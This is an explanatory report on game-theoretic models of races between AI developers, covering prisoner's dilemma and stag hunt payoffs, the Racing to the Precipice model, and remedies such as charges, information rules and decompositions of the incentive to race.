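# How to correct harmful equilibria in race games

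## What a race game is and what it means to correct one

A race game is a contest in which the first to finish wins most of the prize and going faster raises the risk of harm. Economists have modelled patent races between companies, political scientists have modelled arms races between states, and most recent models concern advanced AI. Each player can respond sensibly to what the others are doing, and all of them can still end up worse off than if they had all held back. Correcting a race means changing its terms so that holding back becomes the sensible choice.

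The companies that build the most capable AI systems are in a similar position. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he considered the delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than six to twelve months. Such a delay sets Anthropic back relative to its competitors without obliging them to do anything.

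Any of the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever it liked. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, wrote that the industry's proposals depend on mutual action and to some extent on regulation, because of competition between the companies, a White House unwilling to lose its edge over China, and the prospect of record stock-market listings. Amodei asked for a law that binds every developer. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that there was still no such law eleven weeks after his first essay on the subject.

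To slow this race, Anthropic can change only its own speed. A government can change what a company loses by moving fast, what companies know about each other, or what they are allowed to do. To see which of these changes would work, one first has to write down what each company gains and loses.

### One payoff table

In a game, each player has strategies, which are complete plans for what to do. Each combination of the players' strategies gives every player a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player.

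Take two developers, A and B, who can each race or hold back. The prize is worth 10. If both hold back, nothing goes wrong and they split it. If anyone races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which wipes out the prize and costs each developer 10, whoever caused it. A developer that races against one that holds back takes the whole prize if no disaster comes; if both race, each expects half. So:

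- racing alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6;
- racing when the other also races is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2;
- holding back while the other races is worth −0.2 × 10 = −2.

In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff against a given strategy by the other player. If B holds back, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and −2 by holding back. Racing is A's best response in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy for A. Because the table is symmetric, it is also dominant for B.

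A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. With *u* for payoff and a star for the equilibrium strategies, the condition for A is

*u*<sub>A</sub>(*s*<sub>A</sub>\*, *s*<sub>B</sub>\*) ≥ *u*<sub>A</sub>(*s*<sub>A</sub>, *s*<sub>B</sub>\*) for every strategy *s*<sub>A</sub> open to A,

and likewise for B. Only one player's strategy differs between the two sides of the inequality. The condition therefore leaves open whether both players would gain by changing together, and in this table they would. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium and pays 2 each, while mutual restraint would pay 5 each. That is a harmful equilibrium: no player gains by changing alone, though another set of choices would leave all of them better off.

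A strategy can involve much more than a single choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose their development speed at every moment, so a strategy has to give a speed for every possible history of the race. Equilibrium still means that neither firm gains by changing its strategy while its rival keeps to its own.

### Dilemma, stag hunt and preemption

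The table above is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is each player's best choice whatever the rival does. Promises don't change this, because even if B fully believes that A will hold back, B gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back.

Now let the disaster cost each developer 20 instead of 10 and leave everything else alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
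| **A races** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

Racing is now a developer's best choice only if its rival races. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 and holding back yields 5. Mutual restraint has become an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one. This is a type of coordination game called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

In a stag hunt, A's choice depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 5*p* − 4(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 4*p*, so holding back is at least as good only when *p* is 0.8 or more. A developer that is 75% sure its rival will hold back still races, although it would much prefer that neither did.

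In this example, the game changes type when the shared loss exceeds 15. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for a race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Their model changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the loss from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first.

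The AI companies may be in a stag hunt, although their situation is popularly called a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Someone who weighs the disaster that heavily would presumably hold back if the others did, as in a stag hunt, though his employer's payoffs may differ from his. The distinction between the two games matters because trustworthy assurance that the others will hold back can be enough to stop the race in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

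In both tables, the developers choose once, at the same time. In a preemption game, they choose when to move. In Tan's model, two players each decide when to deploy a system; whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Suppose that deployment costs 1, that it is safe with probability 0.8, that a disaster costs each player 10, and that the follower gets none of the prize. With a prize of 3, deploying first is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.6. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −2, because a disaster harms the follower too. A player who believes that the rival is about to deploy will therefore deploy first, even at a loss. If neither deployed, both would get 0, so a player who expected the rival never to deploy would do better not to deploy either.

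### The planner's benchmark

Externalities make what is sensible for each player differ from what is good for all. An externality is an effect of one player's choice on others that does not enter the chooser's own payoff. In the original table, when A starts to race while B holds back, A gains 1 and B loses 7, but only the gain of 1 affects A's decision. B loses 5 points from its share of the prize and 2 from the expected harm of the disaster.

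To measure the damage, economists imagine a planner who makes everyone's choices and maximises the sum of the payoffs. With a shared loss of 10, the sum is 10 if both developers hold back and 4 if one or both race, so the planner would have both hold back. One racing developer causes all the damage. When the other joins in, part of the prize moves from one developer to the other but the total stays the same, because, by assumption, a second racer adds nothing to the risk.

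In the preemption game, the planner counts the disaster loss twice, once for each player. Deployment is worth 0.8*V* − 2 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 to the two players together, where *V* is the prize. This is non-negative only when *V* reaches 6.25, the planner's threshold. Tan points out that a developer can fully account for its own disaster loss and still deploy too early by this standard, because it ignores its rival's loss.

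The benchmark, the highest total payoff, may not leave every player better off. In a lopsided race, the leader may lose more by slowing down than it gains in safety, and the others would then have to compensate it. This problem does not appear in the symmetric examples.

The sum also covers only the players. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits, and they note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they cared about the losses to society. But counting outsiders can also weaken the case for restraint. Two shops in a price war are in a prisoner's dilemma too, and their customers have no reason to want it corrected. Critics of the AI companies' proposals make a similar complaint. Axios reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture",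 arguing that large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. Even OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo that proposes shared safety standards, credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. An equilibrium that harms the players may still benefit the public, so a planner who acts for the public has to count those gains as well as the public's share of the disaster.

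### Mechanisms and their two goals

A mechanism is a rule that changes payoffs, information or available actions so that a better outcome becomes an equilibrium. Tan's two remedies change payoffs. One charges only a developer who deploys an unsafe system, and the other guarantees a share of the prize to whoever comes second. Evaluators who work inside the companies would change information. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a rival must wait longer to observe a firm's internal progress, because the firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

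Other rules change what the players can do. Amodei has suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving government the authority to block training or release. In an interview reported by Quartz (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the industry has no way to slow down, comparing it to a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

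Companies, not only governments, can create a mechanism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company to recruit and its competitors then copy them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In the terms of the table, this raises the payoff of holding back. It is doubtful that the increase is large enough, and Amodei now wants legislation as well.

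Tan is sceptical of voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection holds in the prisoner's dilemma but not always in the stag hunt, where an agreement can change what developers do by making each more than 80% confident that the others will pause.

A designer can aim to make mutual restraint an equilibrium or, which is more demanding, to make it the only one. In the earlier table with a shared loss of 10, if a regulator charges 2 points to any developer that races, racing alone yields 4. This is less than the 5 from holding back, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But against a rival that races, racing yields 0 and holding back yields −2, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. With a charge of 5, racing yields 1 against a rival that holds back and −3 against one that races. Holding back is better in both cases, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

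The charge has to reach 1 to make restraint an equilibrium, because a developer gains 1 by racing when its rival holds back (its greed). It has to exceed 4 to make restraint the only equilibrium, because a developer gains 4 by racing when its rival races too (its fear). Between 1 and 4, the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other. A charge above 4 removes that dependence, but somebody has to be able to impose it.

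The same two goals appear in Fudenberg and Koh's much richer model. There, safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of disaster. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh condense the risk along a race into one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

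| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | racing; firms level with safety cannot keep pace with it forever |
| between the two cutoffs | both racing and pacing |
| above (1 − *g*)α | pacing; all-out racing is not |

These results hold for strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. In the bottom row, the theorem rules out an equilibrium in which firms race everywhere and always, but it doesn't quite prove that restraint is the only equilibrium. The band between the cutoffs has width (1 − *g*)β, so the more a rival's progress hurts, the wider the range of risks at which firms can get stuck in a race that both would rather leave.

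In one of their numerical cases, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so the case lies in that band. A firm slightly in the lead can keep to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up, and then race. If the rival races throughout, this earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. Racing is therefore the best response, though by only about 1.5%. If the rival would instead slow down too once it caught up, the same slowdown by the leader leads to permanent safety. A firm cannot ensure this outcome by slowing down alone, because it depends on what the rival does next.

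### The order of work

Correcting a race starts with specifying who the players are, what each can do and observe, how they divide the prize, and who bears the loss in a disaster. The next step is to find the difference in payoffs that makes racing a best response. Choosing a remedy makes sense only after that, and it includes working out the remedy's size, since a charge of 2 and a charge of 5 lead to different games. The last step is to test whether the remedy still works if its assumptions fail. For example, if the regulator charges 5 but catches only half of the developers that race, the expected charge falls to 2.5 and mutual racing is an equilibrium again.

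## Writing the race down as a game

The way a modeller describes a race limits the remedies the model can test. In 1903, a British army memorandum considered whether to extend a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the outcomes if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that building was advantageous. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, objected that the memorandum never mentioned a fourth possibility, that neither side would build. The analysis therefore could not have recommended mutual restraint.

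### Patent races and arms races

Economists built formal models of races to study patents. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled identical firms that each invest once. Each firm's completion date is random but tends to come sooner the more it spends, and the first firm to finish wins the whole prize. When more firms enter, each spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner. Loury found that each firm spends more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores how its progress reduces its rivals' chances. He also found that too many firms enter. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) likewise found that competition in research can push innovation past the level best for society. In these models, haste wastes money, but a firm can hurt its rivals only by finishing before them.

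Both models let a firm choose its investment only once. Jennifer Reinganum argued that this was unrealistic, because a rival can get to the invention first at any time and firms adjust their spending as the race goes on.

Once firms can adjust, a small lead may end the race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied two firms that would both expect to lose money if both kept going until one made the discovery. As a firm gains experience, its prospects improve until continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. The firm with a head start reaches that point first. Its rival foresees this and drops out at the beginning, however small the lead. The rival stays in only if it has a chance of overtaking, for instance because a breakthrough could put it ahead or the leader learns of its progress late.

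People who fall behind in a race don't always give up, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reported that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The two results are compatible because unsafe development in that experiment was a way to catch up. People who are behind may take risks if they can still overtake, and quit otherwise.

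Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, changed the question from how much to spend to when to move. If the first firm to adopt a technology does better than the second, each wants to adopt just before the other. The first adoption then moves earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. But if the gain from going first is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms wait and adopt together at a later date that is better for both. Tan's model of AI deployment adds a shared disaster to a game of this kind.

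The study of arms races contributed the idea of the security dilemma, which is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Two states can therefore end up in an arms race even if both would be content with things as they are.

Jervis used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation becomes more likely when the payoffs from cooperating rise, the payoffs from defecting fall, or each side becomes more confident that the other will cooperate. He thought the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before responding. For this reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both superpowers would be better off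 if the Soviet Union made its missiles harder to destroy.

Models of AI races take the prize for arriving first from models of patent races, and the fear of what happens to a player who holds back from models of arms races. Many also add a disaster that harms everyone, including the player who caused it.

### Five choices

A modeller first has to decide who is racing. If the players are companies in one country, a government outside the game can fine them or set rules. If they are states, no higher authority can do this, so each state must have a self-interested reason to keep any agreement. The number of players matters too, since a model with exactly two developers cannot show whether mergers would help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) does examine how fragmented the industry is, and finds that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool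 of resources towards speed.

If the players choose a level of safety, the modeller can test safety standards and subsidies. If they choose a speed, the modeller can test charges on speed or a common rule, and if they choose a date, a mandatory waiting period. In the two-developer example, each developer can only race or hold back, so the example cannot show whether slowing down by half would be enough. Safety research advances at a fixed speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the model can show what faster safety research would do, but not whether a subsidy would persuade a firm to do more of it.

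The loser's payoff also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or pause. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1 and as much as the winner when *W* is 0. A treaty that guaranteed the loser a share of the benefits would lower *W*. A model that fixes the loser's payoff at zero can't be used to test such a treaty.

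Jervis gave an example of how a guarantee to whoever comes last can stop a rush. Suppose that white Rhodesians in the 1970s were all willing to stay in the country if most of the others stayed, but that in a mass exodus the last to leave would get the least for their property. Each would have a reason to leave early. A promise of fair payment to anyone who left would make the whites more likely to stay.

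The fourth choice is who suffers in a disaster. In a repeated race by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces, a company whose corner-cutting leads to disaster loses everything it has earned, but the disaster harms nobody else. Liability for harm to others would therefore have no effect in this model. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, both countries lose *C* in a disaster, whoever wins. If the winner raced, the technology is safe with probability 0.85. A country that races and wins therefore has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where a safe victory is worth 1. This is negative once *C* exceeds about 5.7.

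The modeller must also specify whether a second racer adds to the danger. In the two-developer example, it does not. If the chance of disaster instead rose from 20% to 50% when both raced, with the shared loss still at 10, each developer would expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5 from racing against the other. That is worse than the −2 from holding back while the other races. Racing alone would still be worth 6, compared with 5 for mutual restraint, so each developer would want to race only if the other did not.

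Game theorists call this Chicken. Jervis noted that each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other has to back down. Assurances have the opposite effect from the one they have in a stag hunt, because a developer that is sure its rival will hold back has a reason to race.

Finally, the modeller decides what rivals can see. If everyone chooses once and at the same time, nobody can respond to a breach, so monitoring during the game has no effect. If the race continues, delays in observing a rival matter. A delay kept the laggard in the patent race, but it makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so whether a delay is desirable depends on whether the goal is more competition or less haste.

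### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

Knowing how capable one's rivals are is different from being able to watch what they do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They modelled *n* teams that compete to build the first AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- its capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely;
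- its safety level *s*, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
- its enmity *e* towards the other teams, between 0 and 1 and the same for everyone.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 in a disaster, whoever caused it. Teams don't care who wins when the enmity *e* is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

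The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, a team that abandons all precautions gains one point, while capabilities typically differ by several points. If µ is 0.1, that one-point gain outweighs any difference in capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes µ as the difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

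Suppose that every team knows every capability. The most capable team leads the runner-up by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can respond in two ways:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake. It is less capable by Δ, so it has to undercut the leader's safety by more than Δ. The most it can hope for is a safety level just below *s* − Δ. As success is worth 1 to the winner, this is also its expected payoff.

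Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *se* > Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

This is the formula in the paper, and Armstrong and colleagues give the same explanation, that at that level the runner-up's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

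With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The runner-up then does better by letting the leader win, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it. Overtaking would require a safety level below 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it would be worth slightly less. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because letting the leader win would be worth 0.36 and overtaking almost 0.4.

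In this equilibrium, the most capable team wins however much enmity there is between the teams. It gives up safety only to keep the runner-up from overtaking, and it would still have built the AI if everyone had been careful. The game technically also has more dangerous equilibria, in which the runner-up cuts its safety so far that it would regret winning, and the leader has to cut its safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss those.

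### What more information and more teams do

Now suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were in roughly this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

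*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if this is greater than 1.

In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. The same kind of comparison gives *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again with a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions, and the most capable team still wins.

To find the overall risk, one averages the winner's chance of disaster over all the capabilities that the teams might have. For µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

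| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell when it is close and so don't cut their precautions in response. If they know everyone's capability, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. If each knows only its own, a team takes large risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. As µ grows, the probability that all teams are weak falls much faster than the probability of a close race (as 1/µ<sup>*n*</sup> compared with 1/µ).

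When both µ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know all capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams and both numbers at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know all capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, if they know nothing. The paper's abstract leaves out this exception and summarizes the result as more knowledge meaning more danger.

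Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table. When teams know nothing about capabilities, a team with four rivals wins only one time in five, so it seldom faces the risk created by its own safety level, but cutting safety improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals. When all capabilities are known, risk rises because the leader's average lead, µ/(*n* + 1), shrinks as more teams join. But if teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, more teams can make the race safer, because it is less likely that all of them are weak. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

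Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or setting up joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge. They doubt that anyone can do much about µ, apart from steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage. They are more hesitant about secrecy, because hiding capabilities can weaken the trust an agreement needs.

The information result concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, so citing it against safety inspections would be a mistake. Inspections would help by letting teams observe a rival's precautions and respond to them, which cannot happen in the model because each team sets its safety level once. The result applies more closely to a public ranking that shows how close the leading teams are.

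The model also has no separate parameter for the shared loss. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and since enmity cannot exceed 1, a rival's success is never worse than a disaster. The model therefore cannot show how large the shared loss must be before teams stop racing. It also leaves out harm to people outside the race.

### Choosing a type of model

The right model depends on the remedy being considered, and a more elaborate one isn't necessarily better. For a merger, the model has to let the number of teams vary, but a one-off game may be enough. If the proposal is for teams to watch their rivals and respond when one speeds up, the game has to last long enough for them to do so.

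| Type of model | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One-off safety choice (Armstrong and colleagues) | How much safety do teams give up to win, and how does this depend on enmity, the number of teams and what they know? | Any response to what a rival does, and changes in the lead over time |
| Repeated race (Domingos and Han, in *Humans Are More Diverse*) | How do players react to a rival's last move and to falling behind? | Degrees of safety between safe and unsafe and, in this version, any harm from a disaster to the other players |
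| Timing game (Fudenberg and Tirole; Tan) | When does the prospect of coming second make a player move too early? | How fast and how carefully the players work before they move |
| Continuous speed choice (Fudenberg and Koh) | When will firms keep to the pace of safety research, and when will they race ahead of it? | The firms' own spending on safety, and races with more than two firms |

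## Finding the payoff term that makes racing an equilibrium

A modeller can tell what kind of game a race is by calculating two payoff differences. Removing one payoff term and solving the game again then shows which feature of the race makes it that kind of game.

### Greed and fear

Greed and fear are each the difference between two payoffs:

greed = (payoff from racing alone) − (payoff from mutual restraint)

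fear = (payoff from mutual racing) − (payoff from holding back alone).

"Greed" and "fear" refer only to payoffs here. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, also uses the words this way and excludes their psychological meanings. A developer with generous, calm staff can still have a large greed term, because the term depends on what the developer would earn by racing.

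The signs of the two numbers determine the equilibria:

- If both are positive, racing is dominant.
- If greed is negative and fear is positive, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. This is the stag hunt, and the obstacle to restraint is mistrust.
- If greed is positive and fear is negative, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. This is Chicken.
- If both are negative, holding back is dominant and there is no race to correct.

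When both are positive, racing is dominant, but whether it harms the players depends on a third difference, the payoff from mutual restraint minus the payoff from mutual racing. If this difference is positive, the players would gain by stopping together, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, they are better off racing, and the game is Deadlock.

The laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In a single round, a player earns 2.4 by being unsafe alone, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 by being safe alone. Greed and fear are both 1.4, as they might be in a prisoner's dilemma, but two unsafe players earn twice as much as two safe ones, so each round on its own is a Deadlock. The race as a whole becomes a dilemma only because unsafe choices build up a risk of losing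 everything. Once that risk can exceed about 13%, two players who are always safe expect more in total than two who are always unsafe. The payoffs of one round leave out this risk, so the test should use payoffs for the whole race.

### The two-developer example with any shared loss

The earlier tables for the two-developer example set the shared loss at 10 and then at 20. With *D* for the shared loss and everything else as before, the payoffs are:

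| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −0.2*D*, 8 − 0.2*D* |
| **A races** | 8 − 0.2*D*, −0.2*D* | 4 − 0.2*D*, 4 − 0.2*D* |

The two tests give

greed = (8 − 0.2*D*) − 5 = 3 − 0.2*D*

fear = (4 − 0.2*D*) − (−0.2*D*) = 4.

The shared loss reduces greed because starting a race creates a danger that did not exist before. It does not affect fear because, when the rival is already racing, the danger exists whatever the developer does. Racing then changes only who gets the prize, so fear equals half of a prize that survives 80% of the time, which is worth 4.

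Greed reaches zero when *D* is 15, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at that point. Mutual racing is an equilibrium whether *D* is below or above 15, and no shared loss is large enough to remove it. A similar cancellation occurs in Tan's timing game.

The size of the shared loss still matters in the stag hunt, because it affects how much trust a developer needs. The 80% found earlier for a shared loss of 20 is one case of a general rule. If the rival holds back, restraint is better than racing by the amount by which greed falls below zero. If the rival races, restraint is worse by the amount of fear. With *p* for the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is therefore worthwhile when

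*p* ≥ fear / (fear − greed) = 4 / (1 + 0.2*D*).

With a shared loss of 16, just past the threshold for a stag hunt, a developer has to be 95% sure that its rival will cooperate before it does so itself. With a loss of 40 it has to be 44% sure, and with a loss of 100, 19%. Two races can therefore both be stag hunts but require very different levels of trust, so we cannot tell from the sign of greed alone how good the monitoring has to be.

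Fear is independent of *D* only because a second racer does not raise the chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the chance is 20% with one racer and 30% with two. Mutual racing is then worth 3.5 − 0.3*D* to each, and fear becomes 3.5 − 0.1*D*. Greed is unchanged, so the game still changes type at a shared loss of 15. Above 35, fear is negative too, and holding back is dominant. An analyst should therefore check whether a second racer makes disaster more likely before concluding that a race needs trust.

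### Removing one term at a time

Greed and fear each combine several features of the race, two of which favour racing in the two-developer example. A developer that arrives first takes prize money from its rival, which economists call business stealing and this report calls the contest. A developer that races also ignores the harm a disaster would do to its rival, which is the hazard externality. We can see what each feature contributes by removing it alone and solving the game again. We start from the prisoner's dilemma with a shared loss of 10, where greed is 1 and fear is 4.

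The hazard externality disappears if each developer counts its rival's disaster loss as its own. Each then counts a loss of 20 from a disaster, so the game is the same as the one with a shared loss of 20.

The contest disappears if the developers split the prize equally, whoever arrives first. A lone racer and its rival then each get 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as when both race.

| Term removed | Greed | Fear | Equilibria |
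|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | Mutual racing |
| Hazard externality | −1 | 4 | Mutual restraint and mutual racing |
| Contest | −3 | 0 | Mutual restraint; racing survives only as a tie |

Without the contest, a developer whose rival races gets 2 whatever it does, so even the smallest penalty for racing would make it hold back. The contest therefore accounts for all of the fear in this example. But removing either term makes greed negative, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is the real cause. The same difficulty affects the percentages that modellers report for larger models.

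### Gan's decomposition of the AI race

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, carried out this exercise for the AI industry in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use to make their models more capable. The larger the share, the sooner they finish. Safety research continues at a fixed level, so a slower company reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to keep its systems safe.

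The danger takes the form of a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Each company's payoff is the product of three things:

- the probability that no catastrophe occurs;
- a discount for finishing later, at *r* = 0.25% a month;
- the value of the company itself plus the prize multiplied by its chance of winning.

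The prize makes up half of the industry's total value. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning it but does not guarantee it. In Gan's baseline, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. Gan calls the required amount the hurdle. Let *V* be the hazard removed when all three companies delay by a month. A company that delays alone removes a third of *V*. It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff to discounting and, in the baseline, another 2.5% because its chance of winning falls. It therefore accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25% a month.

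Gan splits this hurdle into three parts. Discounting contributes 0.25 points, which is also what the companies would require if they chose a common speed to maximise their joint payoff. The hazard externality adds 0.50 points, because a company that delays also makes its two rivals safer but gets nothing for it. The contest accounts for the remaining 7.5 points.

To find out how much of the danger the contest explains, Gan removed one term at a time and solved for the new equilibrium:

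| Terms in the companies' payoffs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing carries a 75% risk, which is 69 percentage points higher than the 6% in the last row, the outcome with one common speed. The share of this gap due to the contest depends on which term is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

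The order in which the two terms are removed matters because they multiply each other. A company that receives only a third of the benefit of its own caution needs three times as much hazard reduction to make up for anything it privately loses by delaying, so the 2.5% it loses in the contest adds 7.5% to the hurdle. Removing the contest first eliminates the full 7.5%. Removing the externality first shrinks the contest's part to 2.5%, so removing the contest afterwards eliminates only that much. Neither order is more correct. Averaging them is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but a policymaker who can change only one term should look at the effect of removing that term first.

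### How far to trust the percentages

Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, and nobody has measured them. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the contest's sensitivity to fit that assumption, so the contest term is whatever the other two terms leave unexplained.

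This makes the figure of 7.5 less informative than it looks. For example, the model leaves out the revenue that companies earn from customers during the takeoff. If that revenue makes them hurry, the fitting procedure will attribute its effect to the contest. The calculation does show that, if the companies face a risk as high as 75% and know it, discounting and the hazard externality alone cannot explain such fast development.

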